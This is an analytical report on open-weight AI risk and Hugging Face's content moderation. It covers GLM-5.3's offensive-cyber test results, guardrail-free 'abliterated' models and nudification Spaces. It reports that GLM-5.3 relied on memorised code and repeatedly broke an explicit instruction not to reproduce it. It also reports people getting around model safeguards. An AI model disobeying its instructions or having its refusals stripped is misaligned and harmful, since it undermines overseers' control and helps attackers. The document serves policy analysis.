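| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Take full control of a program in 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects | 4% | 6% |

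GLM-5.2 scored zero on the second test, which Anthropic took as a sign that the newer model had crossed a threshold. In a separate session lasting a day, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. Vonk estimates that removing the model's safeguards costs about $1,200.

The two models' scores are close enough that chance could explain the difference. An attacker can improve on a 12% success rate by trying repeatedly. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. Repetition probably helps less than that in practice, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others.

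Familiarity with the code may have raised the scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source software for GLM-5.3 to find. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Chrome's engine is open source too, so Anthropic's figures may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, which makes the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview more reliable than either score alone.

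Anthropic was assessing a competitor, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It also repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce memorised code, which is a problem for defenders. Irregular advised organisations to test whether such models obey restrictions before giving them more access, which supports Hugging Face's preference for agents that need human approval.

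Attackers have shown interest in these models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Evidence of serious damage is harder to find. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that the case for banning open models is weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released.

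Lambert's point counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker as evidence that criminals are not using the model, because victims often cannot tell which model attacked them. Hugging Face had AI specialists and the attacker's full log, but did not know which model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

Supporters of open release also point out that closed models have weak safeguards. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for all its users at once. Companies have begun releasing separate filters for open models, but these protect only the organisations that install them, and an attacker will not install them.

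### Safety organisations and US policy

Few AI safety organisations have campaigned against open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the month after the industry letter, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that most had stayed quietly neutral. He knew of none that had made the issue central to its activism, but said he might have missed some.

Alexander was neutral too. He expected open models to help criminals, but thought the harm from hacking would grow gradually enough for governments to respond after the first serious incidents. He thought campaigning for a ban before then would use up political influence that safety advocates need for threats that come without warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. He was less sure about biological weapons, since AI might improve quickly from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before any attack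 alerted the public.

Waiting is still risky, because a ban passed after a disaster would come too late to stop the release of the model that caused it. This is the main reason to test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tests of all capable models. The company supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

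The US government has been testing Chinese open-weight models after their release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of a closed Anthropic model released in February, and reported that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which it described as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. NTIA recommended this kind of monitoring in 2024.

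Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* describes a debate in Washington in late July over limiting Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Alexander wrote in August that parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of competition with China but had not asked for a full ban.

A rule based on a model's country of origin would address cyber risk only indirectly, since an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as useful to an attacker. US law is also hard to enforce against a Chinese developer that publishes weights from China. It can be enforced against American companies that distribute those weights, so a restriction would in practice fall largely on platforms such as the Hub.

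## Does Hugging Face's hosting match what it says?

Since 2025, journalists and researchers have repeatedly found material on Hugging Face that breaks the company's own rules about what people may upload. In the best-documented cases, the company removed files only after reporters wrote about them or sent it the links.

### The content policy and its enforcement

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. It also forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, which is consistent with the comparison to malware in the company's 2024 submission to NTIA. The blog post *Announcing our new Community Policy* stressed consent, including people's consent to how others represent their identities.

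Anyone can report a model, dataset or Space. According to *Moderation*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, this opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the company's moderators. A woman who finds a model of herself must therefore draw public attention to it or email the company's safety address. Staff can then gate, disable or remove the file. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary on a website that tracks companies' terms, says they can also suspend the uploader's account, and that users can email to complain about a decision.

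An early test came in 2022 with GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan. Its developer had used it to run bots there. Hugging Face first switched off the browser demo and later blocked downloads. In a draft of its 2023 newsletter on openness, Hugging Face said that when judging uploads it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. GPT-4chan did badly on all three, and it was so notorious that the company didn't have to search for it.

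Most uploads attract no such attention, and their owners say little about them. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 usable models that were on the Hub in June 2024 and found that only 2.2% came with documentation of their risks. Among 789 models on the site's main leaderboard, higher-scoring ones were less likely to have it. Many of the undocumented models are amateur experiments that few people will run. Still, risk documentation is rare on the Hub even though Hugging Face presents documentation as one of the main ways openness reduces harm.

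### Models of real people

In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses, after pressure from payment processors. Its users began copying the banned files to Hugging Face. That July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had uploaded more than 5,000. Most depicted female celebrities. 404 Media had earlier shown that people used such models on Civitai to make pornography without the subjects' consent.

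The copies had uninformative names, so a moderator could not tell from a file's page what it was for. But the reporter identified them using two University of Zurich researchers' list of deleted models, which included a digital fingerprint for each file. A host with the same list could search for exact copies automatically.

The policy did not clearly cover every file. As 404 Media pointed out, nothing in it explicitly forbids a model of a real person, and two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire. A moderator therefore has to judge what a model is for, though uploaders often make this clear. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the paper reports that 96% of the deepfake models targeted women and that many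 showed an intent to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

A week after the 404 Media article, Transformer, an AI policy publication, found dozens of models on the Hub with explicit filenames that named female celebrities. One, available for almost five months, was for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Under Hugging Face's policy, clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas. Transformer reported in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that the company removed only some of the models after reporters sent it the links, and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. Hugging Face's head of communications said that staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. She did not say whether the company searched for it proactively.

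Senior staff had been firmer in public. In a 2024 article for Teen Vogue, they called deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" and wrote that responsibility for it "lies with society as a whole". In its 2023 newsletter, Hugging Face had accepted that, as a host, it had a more specific responsibility for "potentially amplifying harm".

The problem persisted into June 2026, when Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. By then Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress. Most of the uploaders from the previous year still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their files were gone. The company did not respond to Transformer before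 publication.

Finding a renamed copy among millions of files is difficult. Files named for their purpose are much easier to find, and the company could have checked a known offender's other uploads. Transformer made a brief check of this kind in 2025 and found many more.

### The AI Forensics audit

The models in those investigations were files that people download and run themselves. In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics examined Spaces, where a visitor can run a model with only a browser and a photograph. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) combined three tests in *Unmoderated by Design*.

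| Question | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do Spaces contain safeguards? | Nearly 500 popular Spaces | 3% checked their outputs; none checked prompts or uploaded images |
| Will the models undress someone? | The models behind nine leading image editors | Seven complied |
| What do visitors ask for? | 1,081 requests over one week | 73% were sexual |

For the first test, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. This method could miss a filter built into the underlying model or an outside service. The second test partly makes up for that, because the researchers gave each of nine models an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and one undisguised request. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses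 people, report finds*. The sample is small, but these nine models were behind the editors that Hugging Face's own ranking put first.

For the third test, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces with no hint of sexual content and recorded what people asked for. Every request returned an error message instead of an image. About 650 requests, three in five of all those received, were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. These made up 83% of the sexual requests, and 95% of these 650 targeted women. Another 6.7% of the sexual requests, roughly 50, targeted a minor.

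The researchers call the 73% figure a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual use. It is probably a lower bound for Spaces that do. But the figure comes from one week on a few new Spaces, so it does not show how people use image editors across the site. People who got an error message may also have reworded their request and tried again. To protect privacy, the researchers kept no account details, so they could not count users. They also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. A language model classified the requests, and staff checked only a subset by hand.

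Even with those reservations, the findings are hard to reconcile with the policy. They also bear on the company's wider argument that transparency makes AI safer. Outsiders could read the code of the Spaces and test the models without anyone's permission, and they found a serious problem, much as Hugging Face says they should. But Hugging Face, which was able to fix the problem, did not respond. It runs Spaces itself and can switch one off at any time, just as the provider of a closed model can switch off its model.

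### Responses from governments

In November 2025, before the audit, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2025), said that Australians had downloaded models from sites such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. It described hosting platforms, like app stores, as "gatekeepers" of distribution. After eSafety raised concerns about compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms of service to require account holders to take steps to reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

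Hugging Face must also enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, whether from a user or from its own checks. If it does not, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This is the clearest case of a government changing the company's rules, but the company has no duty to enforce them until it learns of a breach, and the new terms do not cover sexual deepfakes of adults.

US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Clément Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit. In her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), she asked how Hugging Face reviewed Spaces before they went live, how many it had since removed, and how people can tell the company that someone used a hosted tool to make sexual images of them. She set a deadline of 20 August. Hugging Face does not appear to have published an answer.

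Hassan also asked about two statements that WIRED had reported. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image editors use safeguards, and had said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. The second statement is plausible, because a Space can run almost any program and one filter would not fit them all. But the company does not need a universal filter to test the most popular image editors, which AI Forensics did by hand. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce NCII. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. A host could use such a system to decide which Spaces to restrict, without reading anyone's prompts.

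*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police portal for illegal online content and the media regulator. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission said it was examining them and pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

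An EU ban on "nudification" systems has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content and those without reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as targeting the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them to make images of real people. A host such as Hugging Face does not clearly fall into either group. Stan argued in July that the ban would miss the point, because the tools do not have to be apps and are available further upstream, on Hugging Face.

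The ban may still affect the company indirectly. Under the Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users store with it, but it loses that protection if it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. If the AI Act now prohibits a particular Space, anyone can notify Hugging Face, which would then have a strong legal reason to take it down. A regulator could also argue that when a company runs a Space on its own servers, it does more than store it, though that argument is much weaker for a model that people download. No court has settled either theory.

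Other laws leave a similar gap. When Transformer reviewed them in June, sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in both the United States and Britain, but neither country had a ban in force on distributing tools to make them, though Britain had passed one.

### Guardrail-free models

A guardrail-free model is an open-weight model that someone has modified so that it no longer refuses requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the Hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in July 2026. Uploaders choose these tags, so the count leaves out any modified model without one. The count also doesn't measure how capable the models are. A small guardrail-free model may be no more useful to a criminal than a search engine, while a guardrail-free version of a leading model could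 help with a real attack.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a model that its developer had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same developer, labelled "unrestricted" or "abliterated", were still on the site in November. The developer says one of them refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it, but that will not deter anyone willing to lie. Other uploaders also advertised models for offensive security, and the makers of one claimed it had produced working ransomware in a test. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others.

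The policy bans models "designed" to do harm, and removing a model's refusals does not necessarily give it a harmful design. The developer of one tool that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that the resulting model is simply "an answering machine". Researchers study such models, and security staff use them to investigate vulnerabilities. If the policy is read this way, Hugging Face could remove a model sold as a weapon and keep one that answers every question without contradicting its policy.

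But the two may be nearly the same file. If Hugging Face judges a model's design by its description, an uploader can comply by deleting a sentence, and the model will be just as dangerous. Enforcing the rule on descriptions would still do some good, since fewer people would come across models advertised as attack tools, but Hugging Face has not done even that consistently. A more useful approach would be to test guardrail-free versions of the most capable models and restrict those that give substantial help with an attack, however their uploaders describe them. That would take more work than reading descriptions, though only a small share of the 6,500 would need it.

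Defenders of hosting reply that determined users can remove a model's safeguards themselves, which is true and, for GLM-5.3, cheap. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals can do this but told Stokel-Walker that offering finished models to "one and all" is different. Making one takes some skill, money and time, while downloading one takes almost none. Removing a model from the Hub will not stop a capable criminal group, but it may stop or delay a much larger number of people who would not have removed the safeguards themselves. Such people probably make up most of the offenders who create sexual deepfakes.

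Banning the Civitai files did not destroy them, because users moved them to another large platform. But they remained easy to get largely because that platform kept them up.

Woodward also regards guardrail-free models as effective tools for defenders. Closed models' safeguards did get in the way of investigating the July 2026 intrusion, but Hugging Face used the standard release of GLM-5.2, so the incident does not show that defenders need a model with its refusals removed.

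何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese report on the Transformer investigation, reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, who helped establish the science behind removing refusals, said he felt torn. He called for research into ways to let users customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

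### Who should decide what to remove

Stricter moderation would give Hugging Face more power over what AI developers can use. The Hub is the default source of models for much of the field, so ordinary developers would struggle to find a model removed from it, even if copies survived elsewhere. The company already has wide discretion. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if AI developments create new risks, which it does not specify. In 2025, the company's own blog criticised AI developers for privately writing safety rules that outsiders could not contest.

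Businesses with no public duty can also press a host to remove something. Payment processors, not a court or a legislature, brought about Civitai's ban. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a chipmaker with models and customers of its own will control these decisions. It might use safety as a pretext for removing a rival's model, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

This objection is strongest where the rules are vague, as they are for guardrail-free models. Hugging Face could limit its own discretion in those cases by publishing the test it applies, giving a reason for each removal and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. The objection is much weaker against removing sexual deepfake tools that name their targets, because the company's written policy already forbids such tools and enforcing it requires no new powers.
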